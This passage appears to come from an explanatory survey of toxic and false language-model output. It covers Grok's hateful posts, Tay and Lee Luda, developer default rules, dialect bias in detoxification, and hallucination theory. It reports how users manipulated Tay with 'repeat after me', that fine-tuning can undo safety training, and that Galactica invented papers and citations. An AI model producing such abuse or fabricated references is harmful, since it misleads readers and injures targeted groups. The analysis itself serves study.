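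Instructions can also make models less toxic, as Kini and colleagues found when they told models to avoid toxicity. Chatbot operators routinely rely on instructions because changing a prompt takes minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer. But a mistake in a prompt can also reach every user at once. xAI had already had this problem in May 2025, when Grok promoted the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa and the company attributed it to an unauthorized change to the system prompt, according to TechNave. Testing each new prompt on a few hundred hostile threads would probably have caught the July problem before release.

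Foreign governments reacted mainly to other posts. Maginative reports that Poland complained to the European Commission about Grok's offensive comments on Polish politicians, and that Turkey decided to block some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so a government's demand for less offensive output may protect the powerful rather than a minority. The US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million six days after the Hitler posts.

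### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft released an earlier chatbot, Tay, on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it within a day. Users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after "repeat after me", and they used this to make it post racist abuse. Some of its other replies were also abusive, apparently because it had picked up material from conversations. Microsoft apologized and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

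Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, attracted about 750,000 users within weeks of its launch in December 2020. Scatter Lab, the South Korean company behind it, suspended it in January 2021 after it told users that it hated lesbians and made demeaning remarks about other minorities. The company had trained Luda on billions of private messages that people had uploaded to another of its apps to have their relationships analyzed. Luda picked its replies from a database of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, so some of its hateful remarks may have been sentences that a real person once sent to a partner or friend. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab for its use of the messages, but not for what Luda had said about minorities.

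The abuse came from live users in Tay's case, from the training conversations in Luda's, and from the operator's instructions in Grok's, so each needed a different repair. Microsoft could have stopped Tay from copying strangers, but that would not have helped with Luda. Scatter Lab had to change its data or filter Luda's replies, while xAI could delete a few lines of Grok's instructions.

Grok's behavior also had more than one cause. The operator told the bot to match the tone of users, so strangers could supply abuse for it to imitate, as they had with Microsoft's Tay on Twitter in 2016. Every hateful reply also became part of the thread, where it could influence the next one. Without hateful text somewhere in its training data, Grok would have had much less to draw on.

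### The harms, and the evidence for them

Being insulted is the most direct harm. Grok replied publicly to real accounts, and some of its posts were about the people it was replying to. A little evidence suggests that abuse from a machine affects people even though nobody means it. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Task* (Roth, Reig, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019), 40 people played a strategy game against a robot that either praised or belittled them. The belittled players did worse, although they knew the robot was running a program. Most of the annotators in DeepMind's filtering study reported that rating toxic text affected their well-being more than similar work did, and none of that text was aimed at them. Neither result shows how long the effect lasts, or whether a machine's insult hurts as much as a person's.

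Abusive text can also harm a group when none of its members reads it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that people need a visible assurance that others accept them as equals, and that public hate speech takes it away. On this view, Luda's remarks about lesbians were harmful even if every user who read them was straight and disagreed. The argument applies less clearly to a private chat than to Grok's posts on X. An experiment can't settle it, because it is about a group's public standing. Whether machine-written abuse leads people to treat the group worse is an empirical question, but there is little direct evidence on it.

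Normalization means that people who see a lot of abuse come to regard it as ordinary. The evidence for this effect is better, but it concerns text written by people. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two large Polish surveys with an experiment. People who more often encountered hate speech found it less offensive and were more prejudiced against its targets. The surveys can't show that exposure caused the prejudice, because prejudiced people may seek out such text. The experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to read hateful or neutral comments, but it measured the effect only shortly afterwards.

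A chatbot could influence readers less than human commenters do if readers dismiss it as broken, or more if they regard it as neutral or well informed. The second possibility is a reasonable worry because xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking, but it has not been established empirically.

Propaganda is the harm with the clearest measurements. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed some 8,000 Americans articles from real covert propaganda campaigns or imitations by GPT-3, which is now an old model. An article's main claim won agreement from 24 percent of people who read no article, 47 percent of those who read the original and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles were therefore nearly as persuasive as the originals, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

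The study doesn't show that cheap propaganda changes public opinion on a large scale, because its participants had to read the articles, whereas a propagandist has to find readers first. Grok's posts were unusual because it already had an audience on X. The articles also read like news and contained little or no abuse, so a toxicity filter would have missed most of them. Detoxification works better against crude incitement than against this kind of propaganda.

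### How developers write the default down

Some developers now publish the rules for what their models should do by default. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority:

1. Root rules are fixed. No instruction can override them, including OpenAI's own system messages.
2. System rules can be changed only by OpenAI.
3. Developer rules can be changed by the companies that build products on the model.
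4. User rules can be changed by anyone who explicitly asks, unless the developer has ruled it out.
5. Guidelines give way even to an implicit request. Asking for a realistic pirate, for instance, is enough to permit swearing.

A root rule covers hateful content about protected groups, including slurs. A user rule covers abuse of individuals, and a guideline covers profanity. All three come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but list no change to any of them.

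Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies much more on judgment. Its seven absolute prohibitions cover things like weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on power grids and sexual material involving children, but not hate speech. Most other behavior is a default that operators (the companies that deploy the model) or users can adjust within limits.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
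| Profanity | Off by default; a user's request or the context can turn it on | Off by default; users can turn it on unless the operator prevents it |
| Personal insults and harsh criticism | Off by default; allowed on explicit request if no other rule forbids it | Users can ask for brutal feedback on their work; operators can't have users demeaned against their wishes |
| Slurs and hateful content about protected groups | Fixed ban, except for discussion in critical, analytical or educational contexts | No absolute ban; the model weighs harms and benefits, and may decline to write racist jokes |

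In OpenAI's examples, the model should write a roast for a short, balding professor who asks for one, but it should not help a student taunt a classmate for being gay. It should write a roommate advertisement that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people. The rule depends on whether the text targets a protected group, however mild or vicious the wording is. Perspective's definition of toxicity would rank many of these cases the other way round.

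The two companies also give different reasons. OpenAI wants to have as few fixed rules as possible and to avoid being paternalistic, so it puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level. Anthropic reserves absolute rules for harms so severe that predictability matters more than getting every case right. For everything else, it asks the model to imagine everyone who might send the same message, and to consider who could be hurt and whether they consented. It openly includes embarrassment to Anthropic among the harms it weighs, which is a reason to avoid racist jokes that has little to do with the people they are about.

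Under OpenAI's rules, a developer could give a chatbot both of the instructions that xAI used. By default, a model should ignore instructions in text it is quoting or reading. A developer can give such text some authority, and telling the model to match a thread's tone comes close to doing that. But the developer can't pass on more authority than it has, so the ban on hateful content would still apply, and the model should have answered casually without praising Hitler. Anthropic's rules would probably lead to the same result by relying on the model's judgment.

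Whether a model would behave this way depends on its training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Fortune (2026) explains that Anthropic has the model criticize and revise its own answers according to the constitution during training. The document therefore helps create the default it describes. A rule learned in training is harder to switch off by accident than a line in a system prompt, but it is still only a strong tendency.

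### Should the limits be adjustable?

Fiction is the simplest argument for adjustable limits. A racist sheriff in a novel may need to talk like one, and polite dialogue would make the book worse and arguably less honest. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore mentions artistic contexts, but its rule on hateful content mentions only critical, analytical and educational ones. The wording leaves open whether a serious novel counts as critical. Anthropic asks its model to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using fiction as a shield, which gives novelists more room but makes them less sure what the model will write.

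OpenAI makes an explicit exception for content moderators, who also have to work with abuse. The model may translate, summarize or classify hateful text that the user supplies, because someone who already has the text gains little from a translation. But it must not add new hateful material, even for research, so it can't do some of the work that detoxification depends on. ToxiGen, for example, includes many machine-written attacks on minorities alongside harmless statements, and Lee and colleagues needed thousands of toxic continuations for their preference pairs. Researchers can still produce such data with open models, so the restriction mostly changes which models they use.

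Rules for reclaimed words are harder to write. "Queer" was mainly an insult for decades, and many people now use it to describe themselves. Such a word can be friendly or hostile depending on who says it, and a model usually can't verify who is writing. OpenAI lists slurs as hateful content without mentioning reclaimed uses. A model that applied this strictly would refuse to use a group's own words with its members, but if it made an exception for them, anyone could get it by claiming to be a member. An adjustable default at least lets a community's own chatbot follow that community's customs.

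The main argument against adjustable limits is that the person who changes the setting is often not the one harmed. A user who turns on profanity in a private chat is the one who hears it, and the professor who asks for a roast is its only target. But when an operator loosens the limits of a bot that posts in public, the insults reach people who never agreed to them. OpenAI's levels only partly address this. A user can explicitly ask for abuse of an individual other than themselves, so a cruel message about a coworker's typing might be allowed if it avoids protected traits and breaks no other rule.

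Adjustable limits also depend on claims that nobody can check. Anyone can say they are writing a novel, and an operator can describe almost any product as satire. Anthropic accepts this risk for most requests, reasoning that a person who lies to get a harmful answer takes on part of the blame and that needless refusals have downsides too. This is reasonable for a single rude paragraph but less convincing for propaganda, where one successful lie can yield thousands of texts.

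Fixed limits also have a drawback. Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained never to produce something may become worse at producing it when there is a good reason. A developer could instead keep the ability and restrict its use, for instance by allowing hateful dialogue only in private writing tools and running a separate filter on anything a bot posts in public. The novelist could still get dialogue for the sheriff, and the filter would have stopped most of Grok's posts, provided it could tell an attack on a group from a quotation of one.

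## Dialects and identities that detoxification removes

Toxicity classifiers often fail to distinguish attacks on a group from the ordinary speech of its members. DeepMind's filtered models lost accuracy on African-American English (AAE) and on text about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar losses with methods applied after pretraining, and attributed them to the labeled comments that all of these methods learn from.

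### Four methods on matched tweets

The team detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways. DAPT trained it further on non-toxic comments, PPLM and GeDi steered its word choice, and an output filter sampled ten texts and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic. All four methods relied on Civil Comments, the labeled dataset also used for DeepMind's output filter.

To separate dialect from content, the researchers used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in White-aligned English (WAE). They also collected 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", after using Perspective to remove the toxic ones.

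They first measured how well each model predicted these tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. In other words, the average probability of each token fell to about a half in the first case and less than a quarter in the second. Perplexity on AAE also rose disproportionately. (The output filter had no effect here because it leaves the model's probabilities alone.)

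Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English (WAE). Plain GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on AAE that it had on WAE, presumably because its training data contained little AAE. As GeDi's strength increased, the ratio grew to almost 400.

A few words can produce a ratio this large. Suppose GeDi's guide model gives an ordinary AAE word a score of 0.05 and the alternatives 0.5. At a strength of 0.3, which the team used in its main comparison, the word becomes half as likely relative to the alternatives. At GeDi's default strength of 30, it becomes 10³⁰ times less likely, so the model will practically never write it. This one word then multiplies the perplexity of a 20-token tweet by about 10^(30/20), or 32, even if the rest of the tweet is as predictable as before. In the team's tests, the default strength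 gave nearly infinite perplexity.

Some of the increase may come from differences between tweets and the online comments used to train the methods, rather than from bias. AAE tweets probably differ from those comments even more than WAE tweets do. The study did not train GPT-2 on a random sample of comments, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the difference in text type alone.

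The human ratings do not depend on perplexity. Each model received the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets and wrote 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. They rated the text from every detoxification method as less toxic, but more than 80 percent of crowdworkers found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. Only DAPT avoided a loss of fluency.

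Quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts. The largest drop was in relevance, where raters preferred GeDi's text half as often as after WAE prompts. After an AAE prompt about confronting a man who disrespects a woman, GeDi continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". GPT-2's weakness in AAE can't explain the drop, because the raters compared each text with GPT-2's continuation of the same prompt. Their judgments of AAE style are less reliable, since many crowdworkers don't know the dialect well.

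### How a dialect becomes a sign of toxicity

Xu and colleagues attribute these losses to two problems in the labeled data. The first is that annotators misread the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes a 2019 study by Sap and others, which found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five tended to flag AAE more often.

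Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' racial prejudice. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The second problem would remain even if every label were correct. Much abuse targets minorities and names them, so the names become statistical evidence of abuse. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 3 percent of the toxic comments and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. The word then appears in 30 toxic comments and 45 harmless ones. A classifier that learns these frequencies will raise its estimate of toxicity from 10 to 40 percent for a comment containing "gay", whatever the rest of the comment is about.

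Detoxification uses this estimate to make the model avoid the word. GeDi's exponent magnifies even a mild bias in its guide model, and PPLM and the output filter use a classifier with the same bias. DAPT has no classifier, but the comments it trains on contain too little AAE and too few mentions of minorities, so GPT-2 assigns lower probability to both.

The explanation fits the results and accounts for why four very different methods failed in the same way. Xu and colleagues did not test it directly. That would have required correcting the labels and detoxifying the model again.

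Xu et al. (2021) were more worried about how detoxification affects a model's users than about the model's perplexity. Speakers of African American English may have to switch to White-Aligned English to get good answers, and a model that avoids a group's name can't discuss the group. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, would talk about Christianity but not about Islam.

Newer methods have the same problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found biases against AAE in the reward models used in preference training. The models' accuracy was 4 percent lower on average for texts in AAE, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). In *Not Safe for All* (2026), one safety filter for image generators flagged harmless prompts in AAE, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful ones. Speakers of AAE can therefore have harmless text removed without getting better protection from abuse.

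### What is left of the dialect in the corpus

A model can't learn a dialect that is missing from its training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining corpora and found AAE in as few as 0.007 percent of documents. They also tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than WAE.

Keeping more of these documents would not necessarily make a model better at AAE. Three native speakers read 1,054 texts from C4 that a dialect detector had labeled AAE. In the published version of C4, about half of the texts with features of AAE seemed unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect. The annotators judged 29 percent of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate, though they often disagreed about this.

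The detector was also unreliable. Even among documents it rated at least 90 percent likely to be AAE, only 23 percent contained recognizable AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Dodge and colleagues used the same kind of detector on C4, so an unknown share of the AAE documents that C4's blocklist removed was probably mislabeled.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

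Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined both ends of the process. They ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use) on sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. One of the filters was the word list behind C4. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by whom the sentence mentioned:

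| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

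C4's word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people at least about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged both at nearly the same rate, so the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that all the systems flag marginalized groups too often.

It is also unclear which sentences these percentages are based on. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100 percent, but for cisgender people they add up to 77 percent.

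If the rates cover only flagged sentences, comparing them across groups can be misleading. Suppose the word list flags 30 out of 1,000 sentences about each group, and other filters flag another 30 about cisgender people but only 10 about transgender people. The word list then accounts for 50 percent of the flagged sentences about cisgender people (30 of 60) and 75 percent of those about transgender people (30 of 40), even though it flagged the same share of sentences about each group.

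The sentences may also differ in content. The researchers looked up named people's gender in Wikidata, so many mentions of cisgender people are presumably names in news reports. Mentions of transgender people may come more often from pornographic pages, in which case a higher rate for them would be partly correct.

This could also explain the most extreme result. The word list flagged 99.3 percent of sentences mentioning Central Americans and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7 percent, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1 percent. All 17 world regions together had fewer than 10,000 sentences. Rates so close to 100 percent suggest that many of the sentences mentioning Central Americans came from one kind of page, perhaps sexual advertising, rather than from a general bias against the region.

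Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the audit and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. The sentences they wanted to keep included political opinions, first-person accounts of discrimination and practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts.

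These percentages probably overstate the systems' error rate. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample has too few of the clear cases that every system would catch.

The students also disagreed with each other more than their 85 percent agreement suggests. Because they kept most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

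κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Advertisements for sex work were one source of disagreement. The students wanted to remove some of them for treating women as goods, and to keep others because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. Two students can't settle how much web text developers should keep, but their answers show that the systems flag a good deal of text that reasonable readers would not delete.

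### Correcting the labels

If biased labels cause the problem, developers can either correct the labels or train a classifier to resist their bias. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared the two approaches on 86,000 labeled tweets.

To reduce the effect of biased labels on a classifier, researchers trained it alongside a second one whose only input was the tweet's dialect, then discarded the second. This should make the first classifier rely less on dialect. They also tried training on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier, because easy examples often contain superficial clues.

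To correct toxicity labels, researchers took tweets in African American English that had been labeled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier found the rewrite harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 changes.

| Method | Non-toxic AAE tweets flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged | All tweets by Black authors flagged |
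|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Second classifier for dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Correcting the labels worked best, even with this crude method, but the resulting classifier still flagged Black authors' tweets about one and a half times as often as white authors' tweets. The first column probably understates the number of false alarms, because the test labels have the same bias. If annotators wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, flagging it counts as correct.

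Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's rewrites in practice, because the model was probably trained on little AAE and could add toxicity. They recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect. Telling annotators which dialect they are reading is cheaper, and the 2019 study showed that doing so changes their judgments.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposes a third approach, adversarial training, which penalizes a classifier when its internal states reveal a text's dialect. Zhou and colleagues considered the improvement small. None of these teams used the improved classifier to detoxify a language model, so it remains untested how much of the gap Xu and colleagues found would disappear.

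### Reclaimed slurs and missing context

Annotators disagree even when they belong to the affected group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that Black people, LGBTQ people and women have reclaimed. Members of each group labeled 100 posts containing a slur against it. Their agreement was only between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale similar to kappa.

Often the posts didn't contain enough information. One woman recognized a reference to Beyoncé in a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", while another thought the same tweet was nonsense. The annotators' decisions also depended on who they imagined had written the post. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited mostly through networks of AI researchers, so the size of the disagreement may not be typical.

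Unlike older classifiers, language models can read a written policy and consider context. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this ability on the same posts with four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems. For all three slurs combined, kappa with the annotators' majority view was between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

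Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' judgments but moved Llama 3 further away. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most after Chance and Chang added a line to its policy permitting reclaimed language. But its scores for derogatory uses also fell, so it would miss more abuse.

The test was harder for the moderation systems than for the annotators, who assumed that the author belonged to the group, while several of the systems were given only the text. WildGuard was also built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The annotators agreed so little with each other that their majority view is an unreliable standard. The general models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the best current models may do better, but they would still lack information about the author unless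 a platform supplied it.

### Should a model use these words itself?

One response is that a model shouldn't use reclaimed slurs at all. A person can reclaim a slur because it was once used against people like them, and a model has no such history. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) adds that when a minority's language is easy to imitate, outsiders can more easily pose as members, as Russian accounts posed as Black Americans. The paper also says that banning whole dialects would give their speakers a worse service than everyone else.

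Surveys of African American English (AAE) speakers have found different preferences about whether models should write in AAE. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), speakers preferred a model that wrote standard English, mainly because the model's AAE sounded unnatural or disrespectful. Black Americans surveyed in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) generally found AI-written AAE credible and wanted at least the option of it. A model that defaults to standard English and lets users switch to AAE would be consistent with both results.

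A model that never writes slurs still needs to understand them. Deas and colleagues make this distinction between understanding and writing for AAE in general, and it matters for the choice of method. Deleting pages from the training data or continuing training on "clean" text changes the model's parameters, so it can harm both abilities. A check on the finished output leaves the model's understanding intact. It can block slurs in the model's own voice while still letting the model answer someone who has used one, provided the answer doesn't need to repeat the word.

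### Languages other than English

Nearly all of this research concerns English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes much more limited resources for other languages. Gehman and colleagues' English collection has about 100,000 prompts. RTP-LX covers 28 languages with a little over 1,000 prompts each, which translators adapted to each culture and native speakers labeled. PolygloToxicityPrompts has 425,000 prompts across 17 languages. Models tended to be more toxic in languages with less training data. Larger models also tended to be more toxic, although size had made almost no difference in Gehman and colleagues' English tests.

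Developers often translate a text into English, detoxify it there and translate it back, because English has better classifiers. The translation can lose tone and cultural meaning, and sometimes adds toxicity that wasn't in the original. Classifiers are also less reliable on text that mixes languages or writes one language in another's script, because their training data contains few examples of it.

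Steering methods need a guide model for each language, and Dan and colleagues consider it impractical to build one for many languages with little data. DExperts worked in English with about 650 toxic comments, so the amount of toxic text may not be the main obstacle. But someone who knows the language has to label the comments used to train its guide model, and the base model must already write that language well.

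Safety training carries over only partly between languages, and later training can undo it across languages. The survey cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small amount of toxic text in one language made a model unsafe in others. In another, a model became less likely to refuse harmful requests after learning a new language from harmless text.

Small classifiers built for particular languages are a promising alternative. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that models' answers in African languages were more often unsafe and badly written than their answers in English. Its 270-million-parameter classifier, trained on English and African-language examples, was competitive with much larger guardrails. The classifier is small enough to run where computing power is scarce, but it was still more accurate in English than in African languages.

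## Galactica: fabricated text from a curated corpus

A model can also write text that is polite but false. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science trained mostly on scientific papers instead of web pages. Its output was less toxic than that of comparable models, but users found that it invented papers and facts, and Meta withdrew the public demo within days. Later theoretical work shows that a model can make things up even if every sentence it learned from is true.

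### The corpus and its scores

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a corpus of 106 billion tokens. About 83 percent came from 48 million papers and similar documents. Most of the rest was program code, encyclopedias and other reference works, and databases of things like proteins. Filtered pages from Common Crawl made up only 1 percent. The team argued that models trained on uncurated text may repeat its misinformation and stereotypes, which is a particular problem in science.

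To measure toxicity, they ran Galactica on 5,000 prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection and scored the output with Perspective. Their chart, which gives no figures, shows Galactica scoring well below the other models, even after very toxic prompts. Galactica also did better on a test of how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, where 50 percent is ideal. It scored 60.5 percent, compared with 67.2 for a version of GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model trained partly on Reddit. For stereotypes about sexual orientation, however, it scored 77.4, about as bad as the others.

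Truthfulness improved much less. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On its multiple-choice version, the largest Galactica model, with 120 billion parameters, chose the true answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for OPT-175B. Random guessing would be right around 20 percent of the time, because each question has about four false answers. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the training data alone can't explain why models struggle with this test.

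### What users found

In Galactica's corpus, reserved tokens mark the beginning and end of every citation, so users could ask the model for a reference at any point in a text. Galactica predicted which paper an author had cited more accurately than the search systems in the study, and the team hoped that models could eventually replace stored documents as a way to access knowledge. But a model that writes references from memory can also cite papers that don't exist.

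Users of the demo soon encountered fabricated text. Vice reported that Galactica credited real scientists with nonexistent papers and linked to nonexistent code repositories. The Signpost (2022), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, mentions a generated text on the health benefits of eating crushed glass and an article about Soviet bears in space that included fake citations.

Less absurd errors are harder to notice. Researchers writing in The Conversation asked Galactica about concepts from their own fields and found that it used the right terms but confused the details of related algorithms. Only a reader who already knew the subject would have caught these mistakes. All these examples come from people who were looking for failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often Galactica fabricated text.

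The demo also had problems with toxicity, despite the good test scores. Critics reported hate speech, and The Signpost mentions generated articles on the "benefits of antisemitism". Perspective might miss such an article if it were calmly worded. A computer scientist found that the demo returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automated filter. Like C4's blocklist, the filter apparently blocked whole subjects along with the abuse.

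Meta took the demo down on November 17, 2022, after three days, but left the model available to researchers. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that people could no longer have fun "by casually misusing it". A year later, Meta's Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that the company had misjudged people's expectations, and that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Her claim about hallucination is plausible, but the article gives no figures for it. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) argued that withdrawing Galactica would solve little, since researchers might use general models that were even less accurate. ChatGPT, which also fabricated text, came out two weeks after the demo closed.

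### Why true text can lead to false text

A model writes new text by recombining what it has learned. If the training sentences are polite, the new ones usually are too, but true sentences can easily combine into a false one. For example, a model trained on "Ada Brown was born in March" and "Carl Green was born in June" can produce "Ada Brown was born in June", which is equally polite but false.

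Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculate how often this has to happen. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements to which it gives a certain probability are, on average, that common in real text. The argument has three steps:

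1. Some of the facts in any new text will be missing from the training text. A good estimate of their share is the share of mentions in the training text whose fact appears there exactly once. To see why, remove one mention at random. Its fact is now missing from the remaining text only if that was its sole mention.
2. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text.
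3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

With a probability of at least 99 percent, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if the corpus is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

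### The birthday example

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their example is birthdays. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

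- s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer.
- w is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday.
- N is the number of training examples.
- δ is the miscalibration.

With s = 0.2, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent. The researchers also prove that some calibrated models do no worse than about 20 percent, so the bound can't be much higher.

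The 20 percent refers to mentions, not people. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 20 mentions each for 40 celebrities and one each for 200 other people. Most of the people appear only once, but they account for just 20 percent of the mentions. The bound applies to questions that come up about as often as they do in the corpus, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors. The model may well have memorized the 200 birthdays that appeared once. The errors come from people whose birthdays were not in the corpus, and the 200 only indicate how common such people are.

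### Writing truthfully requires telling true from false

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which covers errors other than missing facts. They turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false texts. Half of the test texts are real and true, and the other half are random false ones. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

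- It accepts a fraction *a* of the false texts. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them with a probability of at least *a*.
- It rejects a fraction *r* of the real texts. A calibrated model then also writes texts below the threshold with a probability of about *r*. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, where |V| is the number of valid texts, so the rest is false.

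The classifier's error rate is (a + r)/2. Adding the two parts therefore gives

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

So a calibrated model can avoid errors only if its probabilities separate true from false. They may not, either because the model lacks the facts or because it is a poor model. In an example of the second problem, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when the researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it processes tokens instead of letters. Cleaner data would not have fixed this error, but a better model from the same company, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and answered correctly.

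### Assumptions and objections

Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors and that the world doesn't change. Real corpora are worse, so models trained on them should make more errors. Kalai and Vempala allow that other complications could reduce errors, such as real documents containing several related facts. Their proof also requires that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. That assumption fails if, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the pattern.

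The 2023 paper's claim that hallucination is unavoidable applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because its answers don't match how often people write different things. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, since a poorly calibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. Later training can move them away from it, as it did with GPT-4.

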